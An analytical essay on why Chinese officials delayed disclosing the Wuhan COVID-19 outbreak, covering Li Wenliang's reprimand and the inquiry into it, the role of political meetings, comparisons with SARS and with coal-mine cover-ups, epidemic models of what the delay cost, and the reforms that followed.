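On 6 January, Li admitted an 82-year-old eye patient who developed a fever the next day and later tested positive for the virus. Li developed a fever on 10 January and entered hospital two days later. His hospital could not test for the virus until 27 January. His first test, on the 28th, was negative, and a second confirmed the infection on the 31st. While ill, he posted the letter of reprimand on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and became famous.

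At about 9:30 p.m. on 6 February, a state-run newspaper reported that Li had died. Three hours later the hospital said doctors were still trying to save him, then announced that he had died at 2:58 a.m. on 7 February. Some people online suspected that officials had prolonged the resuscitation for political reasons. The inquiry rejected this, quoting a doctor who said the team had not wanted to give up on a young colleague.

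His death brought grief, anger at the government and what Hong Kong Free Press (2020) called "bold demands for freedom of speech". Internet users posted "can't" and "don't understand", the opposites of his two handwritten answers. The central government announced an inquiry the day he died.

### The supervisory commission's report

The National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption agency, sent a team to Wuhan on 8 February. The team interviewed officials from the city's Party committee, government, police, and health, propaganda and internet departments, spoke to the doctors who had treated Li, and collected more than 240 documents. It published its report on 19 March, with a question-and-answer text.

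The commission found that the police should not have issued the letter and had not followed proper procedure. Hu had signed for a second officer, who was not in the room. The commission also found that Li had not meant to disturb public order and that his messages had in effect helped draw attention to the epidemic, but that he had forwarded them without checking them and parts were inaccurate. It judged his medical treatment proper and recorded that his family had received compensation for a death at work.

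The commission could only recommend that Wuhan's own supervisory authorities have the letter corrected. Within hours, the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to Li's family. In a disciplinary notice, they gave the station's deputy head a demerit for misapplying the law and supervising his officers badly, and gave Hu a warning.

Nobody more senior was disciplined over the letter. The report mentions the city's arrangements for controlling the pneumonia, under which the police had acted, but does not say who drew them up or whether they called for action against doctors. It also does not say what the propaganda and internet officials told the investigators. One published question was whether the police had been right to reprimand "Li Wenliang and others", but the answer deals only with Li. The report does not discuss the announcement about the eight or mention Ai Fen. The commission left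 officials' slow response to the epidemic for other bodies to investigate.

Some observers saw the outcome as a real correction. The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases* called it a startling admission of error by a party that tolerates little challenge. Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, argued that Li had been fully rehabilitated and credited public opinion with helping to achieve this. He had a point about public opinion, since a national agency would probably not have investigated a letter from a neighbourhood police station without the outcry.

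Others thought the inquiry had protected powerful officials. The China Project's *CCP report on death of Dr. Li Wenliang scapegoats Wuhan police* objected that the inquiry blamed only local officials and did not specify which laws they had misapplied. China Media Project read the inquiry as the Party's attempt to claim Li as its own. The question-and-answer text stressed that Li was a Party member and accused "hostile forces" of portraying him as a hero who opposed the system.

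The critics have the stronger case on what would happen to the next doctor in Li's position. The commission cleared Li because he meant well and the police had mishandled the paperwork. It did not say that a doctor may share an honest suspicion that turns out to be partly wrong, and until 2025 Chinese law did not protect people who reported such suspicions.

### Zhang Zhan and other independent reporters

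People who reported from Wuhan without official permission fared worse. Chen Qiushi, a lawyer, and Fang Bin, a local businessman, disappeared in February 2020 after posting videos from the city. Chen resurfaced in September 2021, and Fang left prison in 2023 after a three-year sentence.

Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer from Shanghai, posted more than 100 videos from Wuhan before police detained her in May 2020. That December, a Shanghai court sentenced her to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad charge that prosecutors often use against activists. She went on hunger strike, and her jailers tied her hands and force-fed her through a tube, according to CHRD's *张展 Zhang Zhan*, an entry in a database of Chinese prisoners of conscience. Her reporting may not have been the only reason for the sentence, since police had held her for more than two months in 2019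 after she called in the street for the Communist Party to step down.

Zhang Zhan was released in May 2024 and detained again that August, after travelling to Gansu province to help another activist. On 19 September 2025 the court sentenced her to four more years on the same charge. Dui Hua's *Zhang Zhan receives second prison sentence* describes an indictment based on posts on X and YouTube between June and August 2024, which prosecutors said had harmed China's image, although news reports often link the second sentence to Wuhan. Prosecutors also cited her earlier conviction when they asked for four to five years.

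The authorities kept diplomats from at least seven countries out of the trial, according to Reporters Without Borders' *China*. They have also repeatedly refused to let her see a lawyer chosen by her family, most recently in March 2026. In July 2026 a writer accepted a human rights prize for her in Leipzig. She was in Shanghai Women's Prison in late August, and the rights group Weiquanwang still listed her as a prisoner on 30 September 2026.

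## Did the political meetings cause the delays?

Li Wenliang signed his letter of reprimand three days before Wuhan's political meetings opened, so the police did not wait for a meeting to act. The claim that meetings caused the delays of 2003 and 2020 has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that officials hid cases only because a meeting was on. The weak version is that a meeting added to the reasons officials already had to wait.

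If the strong version is right, the silence should start around the time of a meeting and end soon after it. According to *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Financial Information*, a study of Chinese listed companies, temporary suppression should lead to fewer share price crashes around a Party Congress and more afterwards. In an outbreak, the reported case count would stay flat during the meeting and jump after it ended. If the weak version is right, officials should be secretive before, during and after the meeting, and perhaps somewhat more so during it.

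### The dates in 2003

Several events in 2003 fit the strong version. Guangdong's propaganda bureau stopped newspaper coverage of SARS shortly before the National People's Congress (NPC) met, officials told the media not to cover SARS during the session, and the foreign ministry issued a statement as soon as the session closed. The best evidence is Jiang Yanyong's report that health officials told Beijing's hospital leaders to keep quiet to "ensure stability" during the sessions, because it gives a motive as well as a date. His report was second-hand but partly corroborated.

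The meetings do not explain other events well. Guangdong told the public nothing in January, but a secrecy rule that applied all year already covered the outbreak. The propaganda bureau stopped the coverage in February after some newspapers had begun to question the government's handling of the disease, and officials would have disliked such questions at any time of year.

The most serious deception also came after the NPC closed on 18 March. The health minister gave his false figure for Beijing on 3 April, and hospitals were hiding patients from WHO inspectors in mid-April. Officials who had kept quiet only for the sake of the congress could have corrected the count in late March. Perhaps by then they were afraid to admit what they had hidden. In that case the congress helps explain why the concealment in Beijing began, but not why it lasted another month.

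### The dates in 2020

The dates in Wuhan fit the strong version better. The city published no case totals from 6 to 10 January, the same days that its own two sessions met. During the provincial sessions it reported no new cases until the closing day. The total then rose from 45 to 198 in three days.

But officials were restricting information before any of the meetings opened. The Wuhan health commission told hospital staff on 30 December not to talk about the pneumonia, the police announced on 1 January that they had dealt with eight "rumour-mongers", and the National Health Commission banned unauthorised publication on 3 January. Officials prepare for a congress well before it opens, so the strong version could still account for these early restrictions. It would not explain why the city published three rising case totals in the week before its own congress.

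The secrecy also outlasted the local meetings. The Baibuting neighbourhood held its banquet on 18 January, the day after the provincial sessions closed. Lv and colleagues point out that Baibuting had won a national award as a model community in 2001 and that its banquet was a showcase for social stability. The city therefore still wanted to display good order after the meetings had ended.

National officials kept quiet too. After the teleconference of 14 January, the National Health Commission in Beijing prepared for a possible pandemic but told the public little about it until 20 January. The national two sessions, also in Beijing, were still about seven weeks away. Cheng's (2026) review of *Wuhan*, by the political scientist Dali Yang, lists those sessions among the pressures on officials in Wuhan and Hubei. But if officials feel pressure from a meeting seven weeks away, almost any date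 between New Year and mid-March counts as close to a meeting. Respiratory diseases spread most easily in winter, so an outbreak of one in China is likely to overlap with political meetings whether or not the meetings affect how officials handle it.

Even the jump in cases after 17 January may have resulted as much from the new diagnostic criteria and test kits as from the end of the sessions.

### Other explanations for the silence in Wuhan

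The narrow case definition could have kept the count flat even if nobody was thinking about the congress, because new patients were less and less likely to meet it after the Huanan market closed. There may also be a technical reason for the missing notices of 6 to 10 January, because the city was switching to a count of laboratory-confirmed cases, though it could still have published a notice saying so.

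But the definition was only partly a scientific choice. According to Lv and colleagues, the Wuhan health commission added the market requirement to a protocol that national experts had drawn up. *Chinese Crisis Decision Making* (Swaine, 2020) reports that officials were to pass on the criteria only by telephone, in person or by WeChat voice message, which left little in writing. Experts at the hospital, district, city and provincial levels each had to examine a suspected case before anyone could report it as confirmed. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital said an instruction to report cautiously had turned into "trying not to report at all".

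Hospitals could evade the direct reporting system at little legal risk. Lv and colleagues note that the law penalised concealing or delaying a report, but not a hospital's failure to use the system. The standard that required hospitals to enter unknown infectious diseases within two hours was not legally binding.

Scientific error accounts for some of the false reassurance. Yang told Peaple that experts interpreted the first cases in light of SARS, which had come from animals. The specialists sent from Beijing relied on information from local experts, which confirmed their expectations. Swaine suggests that the chaotic response to SARS had also taught officials to wait for clear criteria and expert consensus before announcing anything. But an honest mistake about how the virus spreads does not explain why a hospital would forbid its doctors to discuss it.

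Economic interests and the coming holiday gave officials further reasons to play down the risk. Wuhan had just hosted the Military World Games, and Yang describes the city's mood that autumn as almost euphoric. The city's tourism department went ahead with its Spring Festival promotions, including free tickets to attractions, and Hubei's Party secretary and governor attended the provincial holiday gala. Swaine thinks officials may also have been reluctant to disrupt travel for huge numbers of people without firm proof that the disease was dangerous. These motives were present during the same weeks as the meetings, so we cannot use the dates to separate their effects. Unlike the meetings, the motives continued after 17 January.

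The remaining possibility is that Beijing ordered the concealment. Lv and colleagues consider this alongside the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory, and find that the local authorities' conduct does not fit it. The city closed the market a day after it publicly confirmed the cases, and it required exposure to the market for a diagnosis. A national hygiene campaign then targeted markets in mid-January. These measures are good evidence that officials believed the market was the source, but weaker evidence against an order to keep quiet, because a city can close a market and still withhold its case numbers. The National Health Commission did order people to keep quiet in a directive of 3 January, but no published document shows Beijing telling Wuhan to falsify its count.

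Yang's account is close to the weak version. He told Peaple that the media want bad news to disappear in early January, and that this gave officials "a very strong incentive" to put off reports of the virus. Nobody needed to give an order, because everyone understood what to do. According to Cheng, however, the book's central argument is about fragmented administration and routines that put political stability first, and the meetings are only one of the pressures it describes. The dates also suggest that the meetings were a secondary cause. They probably made officials in Wuhan quieter between 6 and 17 January, but most of the secrecy would have existed without them.

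### Coal mines during the two sessions

Two outbreaks are too few to separate the effect of a meeting from everything else that happens in January. Coal mining provides far more cases, since it was killing thousands of Chinese workers each year in the 2000s. *The impact of political cycle* (Nie, Jiang and Wang, 2013) used monthly figures for each province from 2000 to 2010 and found significantly fewer accidents and casualties while a province held its two sessions, after adjusting for other differences between periods. The drop was larger in provinces with more media exposure, and in those where the vice-governor in charge of safety might be given another term.

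The fall could mean that fewer miners died or that officials hid more of the deaths. Nie and colleagues favour the first explanation, concluding that mines seem to have had fewer accidents because the authorities held down production, not because safety measures improved. Digging less coal exposes fewer people to danger, so the restriction would have saved lives, but only while it lasted. Similarly, Shi, Shi and Guo describe in *Political Blue Sky* how local governments take urgent measures against air pollution around their two sessions, which clear the sky temporarily. Officials evidently change real conditions for a meeting, as well as what they report.

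But the mining figures come from people with strong reasons to falsify them. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) collects 180 cases of concealment from official, court and media sources. In July 2005 an explosion killed 36 miners, and the owner moved 17 of the bodies to neighbouring Inner Mongolia with the approval of two senior county officials. After a blast in July 2008 killed 34 miners and a rescuer, the mine's managers had bodies moved, destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan, which kept the disaster out of the news for 85 days.

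Local officials sometimes have a financial reason to hide accidents. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) describes a flood in July 2001 that killed 81 miners in the southern region of Guangxi. Local officials helped the mine's owner hide it, and investigators later found that the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years. A State Council inquiry found that the Babao mine had covered up six deaths in five accidents in 2012, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Coal mine found to have concealed numerous deaths and accidents*.

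The rules for reporting accidents add to the temptation. An accident that kills three to nine people goes to the provincial safety authorities, and one that kills ten or more goes to the national agency. Senior officials are held responsible once deaths pass certain thresholds, so they too can gain from a lower figure. Local branches of the safety agency depend on local governments for money, much as local disease control centres do. China introduced prison terms and heavy fines for concealing accidents, but Yang and colleagues found the authorities rarely impose them.

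The disasters of 2001, 2005 and 2008 all happened in July, months away from any "two sessions" meetings. Officials and mine owners therefore had enough reason to hide deaths at any time of year, as the weak version would predict. The drop in deaths during the sessions probably reflects both less digging and more hiding, and the finding about media exposure doesn't show how much each contributed. Deaths are harder to hide where the press is more active, which suggests that deaths really did fall. But officials there also have more to lose from an accident during the sessions, so they have more reason to hide one.

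A provincial government can tell mines to stop digging for two weeks and let them catch up later, but it cannot pause an epidemic. An official who wants a quiet congress during an outbreak has to contain the disease, which usually means alarming people, or say nothing about it. The mining study is good evidence that officials behave differently during the two sessions, but it does not show that they conceal diseases because of the meetings.

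### Ambitious mayors and COVID-19 cases

If career incentives drive concealment, officials with the best prospects should behave differently from the rest. Zeng and Yi (2022), in *The impact of accountability on local officials' behavior*, tested a related idea using data on confirmed COVID-19 cases in 237 Chinese cities from 1 January to 5 May 2020. They measured a mayor's prospects by promotion speed, which is 1 divided by the age at which the mayor reached a certain official rank. A mayor who reached it at 40 scores 0.025, and one who reached it at 50 scores 0.02. China has strict age limits for officials, so a mayor who reaches the rank younger can rise further before retiring.

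Zeng and Yi's model assumes that the chance of punishment rises in proportion to the number of confirmed cases, and that fast-rising officials lose more if punished. It therefore predicts that these officials gain more from keeping cases down. The results matched this prediction for mayors, though the effect was small. Reaching the rank a year earlier was associated with 0.46 percent fewer confirmed cases for a mayor promoted at 53, and 1.12 percent fewer for one promoted at 34. Zeng and Yi conclude that holding officials accountable made them fight the epidemic harder.

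The same model also implies that ambitious mayors have a reason to under-report. Punishment in the model depends on confirmed cases, not infections, and a mayor can reduce confirmed cases by testing fewer people. Zeng and Yi took their numbers from the websites of provincial and city health commissions, so they cannot tell whether a city with lower numbers had fewer infections or under-reported them.

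The statistics are also fragile. Zeng and Yi could not use city fixed effects, the usual method of removing lasting differences between cities, because a mayor's promotion speed does not change from day to day. In their simplest regression, promotion speed had no significant effect. Another estimate implies that cities whose mayors had a professional title, such as engineer or associate professor, had 99.87 percent fewer cases than cities whose mayors had none, which is not believable.

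The study also left out the higher-ranking "sub-provincial" cities, including Wuhan. Most of the cases it counts date from after 22 January, when the leadership had already ordered officials to be open. It therefore provides little evidence about the incentive to conceal in the first weeks, and it did not test the effect of meetings.

### Local or central responsibility

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, blamed the rules on disclosure rather than the meetings. "As a local government, we can only disclose information after being authorized," he told state television on 27 January, as quoted in China Daily's *Wuhan mayor says will resign if it helps control outbreak*. The premier, Li Keqiang, had arrived in the city hours before the broadcast, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Zhou also admitted that the city had disclosed information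 late and had not used it well.

The law partly supports him, since it allowed the national health ministry to authorise provinces, but not cities, to announce outbreaks. But Wuhan had published three case totals by 5 January, so the city either had permission or published them without it. There is no evidence that anyone withdrew permission on 6 January. The need for authorisation also didn't oblige the city to tell the public that it had found no clear evidence of spread between people.

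Yang thinks local and national officials were already preparing to blame each other before the mayor spoke. Yang told Peaple that on 19 January the local authorities praised their own work and stressed that the National Health Commission had been leading them. The commission also praised itself, but added that the main responsibility was local.

Xi Jinping's claim that he issued instructions about the virus on 7 January makes it harder to blame only Wuhan. Swaine considers it unusual that the Party published the speech containing this claim so quickly and that Xi stressed a specific date. He thinks both were probably meant partly to deflect criticism. But if the claim is true, the top leadership knew of the outbreak 13 days before Xi first spoke about it in public. Otherwise, the Party published a false account of its leader's response.

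What Xi understood about the outbreak on that date matters more than whether he had heard of it. Yang thinks because information about new cases stayed in Wuhan, national experts concluded that the outbreak was limited and under control, and Xi went ahead with a state visit to Myanmar.

Swaine gives the central government a larger share of the blame. National Health Commission officials repeated the local authorities' optimistic statements about contagion, and as late as 19 January, central and local experts told state media that the disease was preventable and controllable. By the first days of January, central authorities were also helping to control information. Even so, he finds no clear proof that anyone deliberately covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious. He attributes the failure to strict diagnostic criteria, the need for approval at each level, the approaching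 holiday and national experts who deferred to their local counterparts, and does not list the political meetings as a cause. He relied almost entirely on Chinese open sources, which the government controls, and acknowledges that they may be inaccurate.

The two accounts are consistent if responsibility is divided by date. Until the end of December, officials in Wuhan and Hubei knew about the outbreak but the central government did not. In the first half of January, the local authorities withheld evidence of contagion, while the National Health Commission restricted what laboratories and scientists could publish. After 14 January, when the commission had been told to prepare for a pandemic, the central government was mainly responsible for the decision not to warn the public. The meetings in Wuhan can therefore help explain only the local part of the delay.

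### Who was punished

The Party dismissed a national minister and the mayor of Beijing in 2003, but punished only local officials in 2020. The central authorities began removing officials in early February. Public anger grew after Li Wenliang died on 7 February, and on 13 February the authorities removed the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan, Jiang Chaoliang and Ma Guoqiang. According to ABS-CBN's *Wuhan mayor to step down*, their replacements were Ying Yong, previously the mayor of Shanghai, and Wang Zhonglin, the Party chief of Jinan.

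The 2020 dismissals included the most powerful officials in the city and province but no one at the National Health Commission. In June 2020, Swaine found that apparently no central official had been punished, although the commission's staff had repeated the false reassurances. Local leaders could conclude that a large outbreak ends careers, while officials in Beijing had less reason to fear passing on a reassuring local report without checking it.

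It is also unclear whether the Party was punishing concealment or the size of the outbreak. Zeng and Yi write that the central government usually uses the number of confirmed cases to decide whether to hold local officials accountable. Officials judged this way have reason both to contain a disease and to avoid confirming cases.

Zhou, the mayor, said in his January interview that he and Ma were both willing to resign to satisfy the public, according to Global Voices' *Public outcry over Wuhan coronavirus leads to blame game in China* (2020). Caixin's *Wuhan Mayor Offers to Resign Over Coronavirus Response* (2020) linked the offer to the decision to lock down the city, not to the late disclosure. Ma lost his job 17 days after the interview, while Zhou kept his for almost a year. Caixin's *Former Wuhan Mayor Moved Sideways on Anniversary of Lockdown* (2021) reported that Zhou, aged 58 and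 two years short of retirement, moved in January 2021 to the leadership of Hubei's political advisory body, whose annual meeting is one of the two that make up the provincial two sessions.

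## What did the delay in Wuhan cost?

Wuhan stopped publishing case totals on 6 January 2020. Fourteen days later, Zhong Nanshan told the country that the virus was spreading between people. The harm from the delay depends on how fast the virus spread in those two weeks, and on what people and governments would have done if they had known.

### Two weeks of exponential growth

An epidemic grows exponentially when each infected person infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists often describe its speed by the doubling time, the number of days it takes for infections to double. If the doubling time is *d* days, infections multiply by 2 to the power of *t*/*d* over *t* days.

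*High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* (Sanche, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first estimates of the doubling time of infections in Wuhan were six to seven days. If infections double every six days, 100 become 200 after six days, 400 after twelve and about 500 after two weeks. A two-week delay therefore multiplies infections about fivefold, and the last two days add about as many infections as the first six.

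The virus may have spread much faster than that. Using case reports from across China and travel data, Sanche and colleagues estimated that infections in Wuhan doubled every 2.3 to 3.3 days, which would mean a 19- to 68-fold increase in two weeks. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* (Muniz-Rodriguez, Chowell and colleagues, 2020) gives 2.5 days for Hubei between 20 January and 9 February. But by then laboratories were testing many patients whom officials had earlier left out, so reported cases may have risen faster than infections. The review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* found 11 studies with doubling times from 2.3 to 7.4 days. A fivefold increase is therefore a cautious estimate.

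### How many people had the virus

On 17 January, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published *Report 1*, which estimated the size of Wuhan's outbreak without data from the city's hospitals. They started from the three patients found abroad by then, two in Thailand and one in Japan. They calculated that about 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people, and assumed that ten days passed between infection and detection. The chance that an infected person would be detected abroad was therefore 10 × 3,301 ÷ 19 million, or about 1 in 575. From the three patients, *Report 1* estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had symptoms by 12 January, 42 times the official count of 41.

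Three patients are a small sample, so the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 427 to 4,471. The estimate fell to 996 if the airport served only the city's 11 million residents, and a fourth patient abroad would have raised it to 2,298. But even in the most cautious scenario, the lower bound was 190, more than four times the official figure.

The estimate covers only people ill enough to need hospital care, so the total number of infections was probably higher. The gap between 41 and 1,723 includes patients no doctor had tested, so it does not measure how many cases officials hid.

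Chinese officials could have made the same calculation when Thailand announced its first case on 13 January. From that case alone, they would have estimated hundreds of serious cases in Wuhan, although an estimate based on one case is very uncertain.

The Imperial team's *Report 2* (2020) raised the estimate to 4,000 cases by 18 January. The team warned against concluding that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because too few patients had been found abroad to show a growth rate. Later estimates for January differ widely. *Estimating the daily trend in the size of the COVID-19 infected population* puts the number of cases in Wuhan on 20 January at 17,013, when the city's count was 258. *The Extent of Transmission of Novel Coronavirus in Wuhan, China, 2020* (Nishiura, Jung and colleagues, 2020) gives a much lower figure for the whole country on 24 January. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19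 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* lists two more estimates, made with similar methods, that differ by a factor of six.

| By | Estimate (range) | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 3,229 (3,139–3,321) | Cases in Wuhan | *Estimating the daily trend in the size of the COVID-19 infected population* |
| 12 January | 1,723 (427–4,471) | Wuhan patients ill enough for hospital | Imai and colleagues |
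| 18 January | 4,000 (1,000–9,700) | Wuhan patients ill enough for hospital | *Report 2* |
| 20 January | 17,013 (16,539–17,498) | Cases in Wuhan | *Estimating the daily trend in the size of the COVID-19 infected population* |
| 22 January | 12,400 (3,112–58,465) | Infections in Wuhan | *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* |
| 24 January | 5,502 (3,027–9,057) | Infections in China | Nishiura and colleagues |
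| 25 January | 75,815 (37,304–130,330) | Infections in Wuhan | *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* |

The narrow ranges in the first and fourth rows account only for statistical error within one model. The other rows show how much the estimates depend on the choice of model. All the estimates put infections in the thousands or tens of thousands by the third week of January, when the official count was in the hundreds.

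*China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (Associated Press, 2020) reports that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in the six days between the confidential teleconference of 14 January and Zhong's announcement. The article bases this figure on internal documents and experts' estimates but does not show the calculation. The figure includes people who would have caught the virus anyway. For example, someone infected on 13 January could still have passed the virus to a spouse even if the government had warned the public the next day.

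### What earlier measures might have prevented

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by the delay comes from *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020), a paper in *Nature* that simulated the epidemic in 340 mainland cities. Its model divides each city's population into people who can catch the virus, people who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, people who can pass it on, and people who have recovered or isolated themselves. Each day, the model moves some infected people between cities in proportion to journeys recorded by smartphones that used the location services of Baidu, a Chinese internet company.

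Lai and colleagues estimated that mainland China had 114,325 COVID-19 cases by 29 February 2020. They ran their simulation 1,000 times, starting each run with five infected people in Wuhan on 1 December 2019. They assumed an R₀ of 2.2 and an average of 5.2 days before an infected person became infectious.

"Acting" in this model means introducing three groups of measures together: restricting travel between cities, finding and isolating patients faster, and reducing contact between people by closing workplaces, extending school holidays and cancelling gatherings. China introduced most of them within days of the Wuhan lockdown on 23 January. Moving the whole package earlier or later gave these results, with the range covering the middle half of the simulations:

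| Timing of all three groups of measures | Effect on cases in mainland China |
|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer (93–97%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer (81–90%) |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer (50–82%) |
| One week later | 3 times as many (2–4) |
| Two weeks later | 7 times as many (5–10) |
| Three weeks later | 18 times as many (11–26) |

Earlier action would also have limited how far the virus spread. The number of affected cities would have fallen from 308 to 192 if the measures had started one week earlier, to 130 if two weeks earlier, and to 61 if three weeks earlier.

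These percentages are close to what simple arithmetic gives for an epidemic that doubles about every five days. One of the journal's referees similarly wrote in the published *Peer Review File* that the benefits of acting earlier followed directly from the analysis and were not surprising, and that they applied only to the first wave unless the measures were permanent. Lai and colleagues replied that they had taken the model's inputs from earlier studies, movement data and reporting delays, and had not fitted it to case counts. The simulated epidemic still peaked at about the right time, which supports the model. But the exact percentages depend on the assumed speed of growth, and if the virus spread as fast as Sanche and colleagues believe, each week of delay did more harm.

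Like the model, some evidence from real cities suggests that earlier action reduced cases. One study summarised in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* found that cities which imposed more than two control measures before their first confirmed case had 37 percent fewer cases in the following week than cities that started later. The cities that acted early may also have differed in other ways that affected their case numbers.

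Of the three estimates, the 66 percent reduction from acting one week earlier is the best guide to what China's leaders could have achieved given what they already believed. One week before the lockdown was 16 January, two days after Beijing had told every province to prepare for a pandemic. Three weeks before it, on 2 January, Wuhan had announced 27 cases and the China CDC had not finished sequencing the virus, and no government would have restricted travel across a whole country on that evidence.

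### The difference between a warning and a lockdown

Lai and colleagues modelled the effect of earlier government measures, not of an earlier public warning, but people often cite these figures as the harm caused by secrecy. The Associated Press, apparently relying on the same model, wrote that warning the public a week earlier to keep their distance, wear masks and limit travel could have cut cases by up to two thirds. But the model left out masks and personal hygiene for lack of data, and those are the precautions people can most easily take for themselves once they know of a danger.

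Dali Yang makes the strongest case that information alone would have helped. He told Peaple that "the mere mention that this was a SARS-like virus" would have made the public respond much faster. People in China had painful memories of 2003 and would generally have taken precautions if advised to, whereas people in many other countries would have resisted wearing masks. Yang agrees that nobody could have locked down a city of more than 10 million people at once, but suggests that the authorities could have closed off particular neighbourhoods and prepared everyone else to protect themselves.

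People's behaviour before 20 January fits his argument. Shangguan, Wang and Sun (2020), in *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China*, searched Baidu's index of news coverage and found very few reports about the pneumonia between 1 and 19 January. They write that residents of Wuhan kept visiting shopping malls, supermarkets and entertainment venues in large numbers until the 20th. Some of them would surely have stayed home if the city had mentioned SARS.

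Openness would also have helped doctors find patients. In the *Nature* model, cases would have been about five times as high without faster detection and isolation, and 2.6 times as high without the reductions in contact. The average time from first symptoms to a laboratory diagnosis fell from 12 days early in the outbreak to three in early February. Wuhan could have begun to shorten it weeks sooner, without a lockdown, by dropping the requirement that patients had contact with the market and letting doctors discuss their cases. Chinazzi's *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* likewise concludes that early detection, hand washing and isolation at home were likely to do more than travel restrictions. In that model, the ban on leaving Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days.

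Outside experts might also have corrected the theory about the market sooner. Specialists from Hong Kong and Taiwan visited Wuhan in mid-January, and Yang credits their pointed questions about particular cases with making Chinese health officials more alert to the danger.

A warning alone may not have been enough. When Guangdong acknowledged its outbreak in February 2003, residents rushed to buy antibiotics and vinegar, neither of which stops a virus. A frightening announcement before the Lunar New Year might also have led some people to leave Wuhan early and take the infection with them. In the *Nature* model, when detection was faster but contact wasn't reduced, infections eventually grew exponentially again.

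Some specialists also defended the timing. Ray Yip, who founded the China office of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told the Associated Press that officials "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing", and that waiting until 20 January to sound the alarm was "not an unreasonable delay". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, said that a premature alarm damages health officials' credibility. Hospitals used the six days to prepare. Peking Union Medical College Hospital told its staff on 18 January to adopt strict isolation, and the next day a health expert saw workers at another hospital preparing a building with hundreds of beds.

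But those preparations could not replace the precautions people would have taken if they had known they were at risk. Zuo-Feng Zhang, an epidemiologist in Los Angeles, thought acting six days earlier might have kept Wuhan's medical system from collapsing. Cowling's concern about false alarms is also less persuasive for this period, because the National Health Commission already considered the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS.

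### Could China have prevented the pandemic?

According to The Critic's *How not to investigate the origins of Covid*, the main conclusion of Yang's book is that the pandemic could probably have been prevented if the Wuhan authorities had acted differently in the last days of 2019 and the first week of 2020. In his interview with Peaple, Yang emphatically agreed that openness could have reduced the spread, a more modest claim with much better evidence.

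Prevention was difficult partly because many infections went unnoticed. Countries stopped SARS in 2003 largely by isolating people who were ill, but people with COVID-19 can infect others before they feel ill. *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset* (Bushman, Worby and colleagues, 2021) examines the two periods separately for this reason. *Analysis of the real number of infected people by COVID-19* cites an estimate that 86 percent of infections in China went undocumented before the travel restrictions of 23 January. Those infections include many patients whom Wuhan's narrow case definition had kept out of the count, so better reporting would have found some of them, but probably not all.

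This weakens the model in *Nature* too. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, a Johns Hopkins review of the study, notes that the model assumes detected patients infect nobody else and that it implies China found more than half of all cases. If most infections went undetected, isolating known patients would have achieved less than the model suggests.

It is also uncertain how much people had to change their behaviour. An outbreak shrinks only if precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/R₀ of infections. With an R₀ of 2.2, that threshold is 55 percent, which a frightened and cooperative public might nearly reach. With the 5.7 that Sanche and colleagues estimated, it is 82 percent, which would be very hard to reach without compulsory measures.

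Even very early measures would have left the virus in circulation, since a 95 percent reduction from 114,325 cases leaves about 5,700 across 61 cities. Mainland China eliminated SARS after a similar number of cases, so the figure does not rule out containment, but a virus that spreads before symptoms appear is much harder to eliminate. The virus had also left China by 8 January, when Thai officials stopped the first infected traveller.

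Other governments might have failed to use an earlier warning, as many failed to use the one they got. The Associated Press notes that the United States still had nearly two months to prepare after the announcement of 20 January, during which President Trump dismissed the threat and the government distributed faulty tests. This is a good reason not to blame the whole pandemic on Wuhan, but the delay still did harm, because fewer infections there would have meant fewer infected travellers, however badly foreign leaders responded.

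An honest warning in the first week of January would very probably have made China's first wave smaller and slowed the spread abroad. To prevent the pandemic, health workers would have had to find and stop every chain of infection, including those that travellers had already started elsewhere. A warning would have improved their chances, but the available models cannot show that success was likely.

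## What did China change after Wuhan, and is it enough?

Xi Jinping set out a reform agenda in February 2020, while Wuhan was still locked down. As Dali Yang recounts in his 2026 paper on the reforms, Xi told a Party commission that some places had responded to the epidemic with confusion and had reversed policies within a day. He called for new laws and a stronger disease control system, but did not mention the political pressures that had kept officials quiet. The main new rules on reporting an outbreak did not become law until 2025.

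### Five years from agenda to law

By the end of April 2020, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) had a plan to draft or revise 17 laws by the end of 2021, and 13 more in coordination with them. It moved fastest on animals and laboratories. It banned eating most wild land animals in February 2020, and in October it passed the Biosecurity Law, which it had first discussed in October 2019, before the outbreak. The law treats epidemics, laboratory safety and biotechnology as matters of national security, and forbids anyone to obstruct others from reporting an infectious disease.

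In May 2021 the government created the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration, which sits under the National Health Commission and directs the professional work of the local centres for disease control (CDCs), which the China CDC could only advise. Provinces and cities were slow to set up their own branches. Hubei opened its branch in May 2023, and national officials did not announce that every level had one until September 2024. Until December 2022, health staff were busy with zero-COVID, the policy of stopping every chain of infection through lockdowns, quarantine and mass testing.

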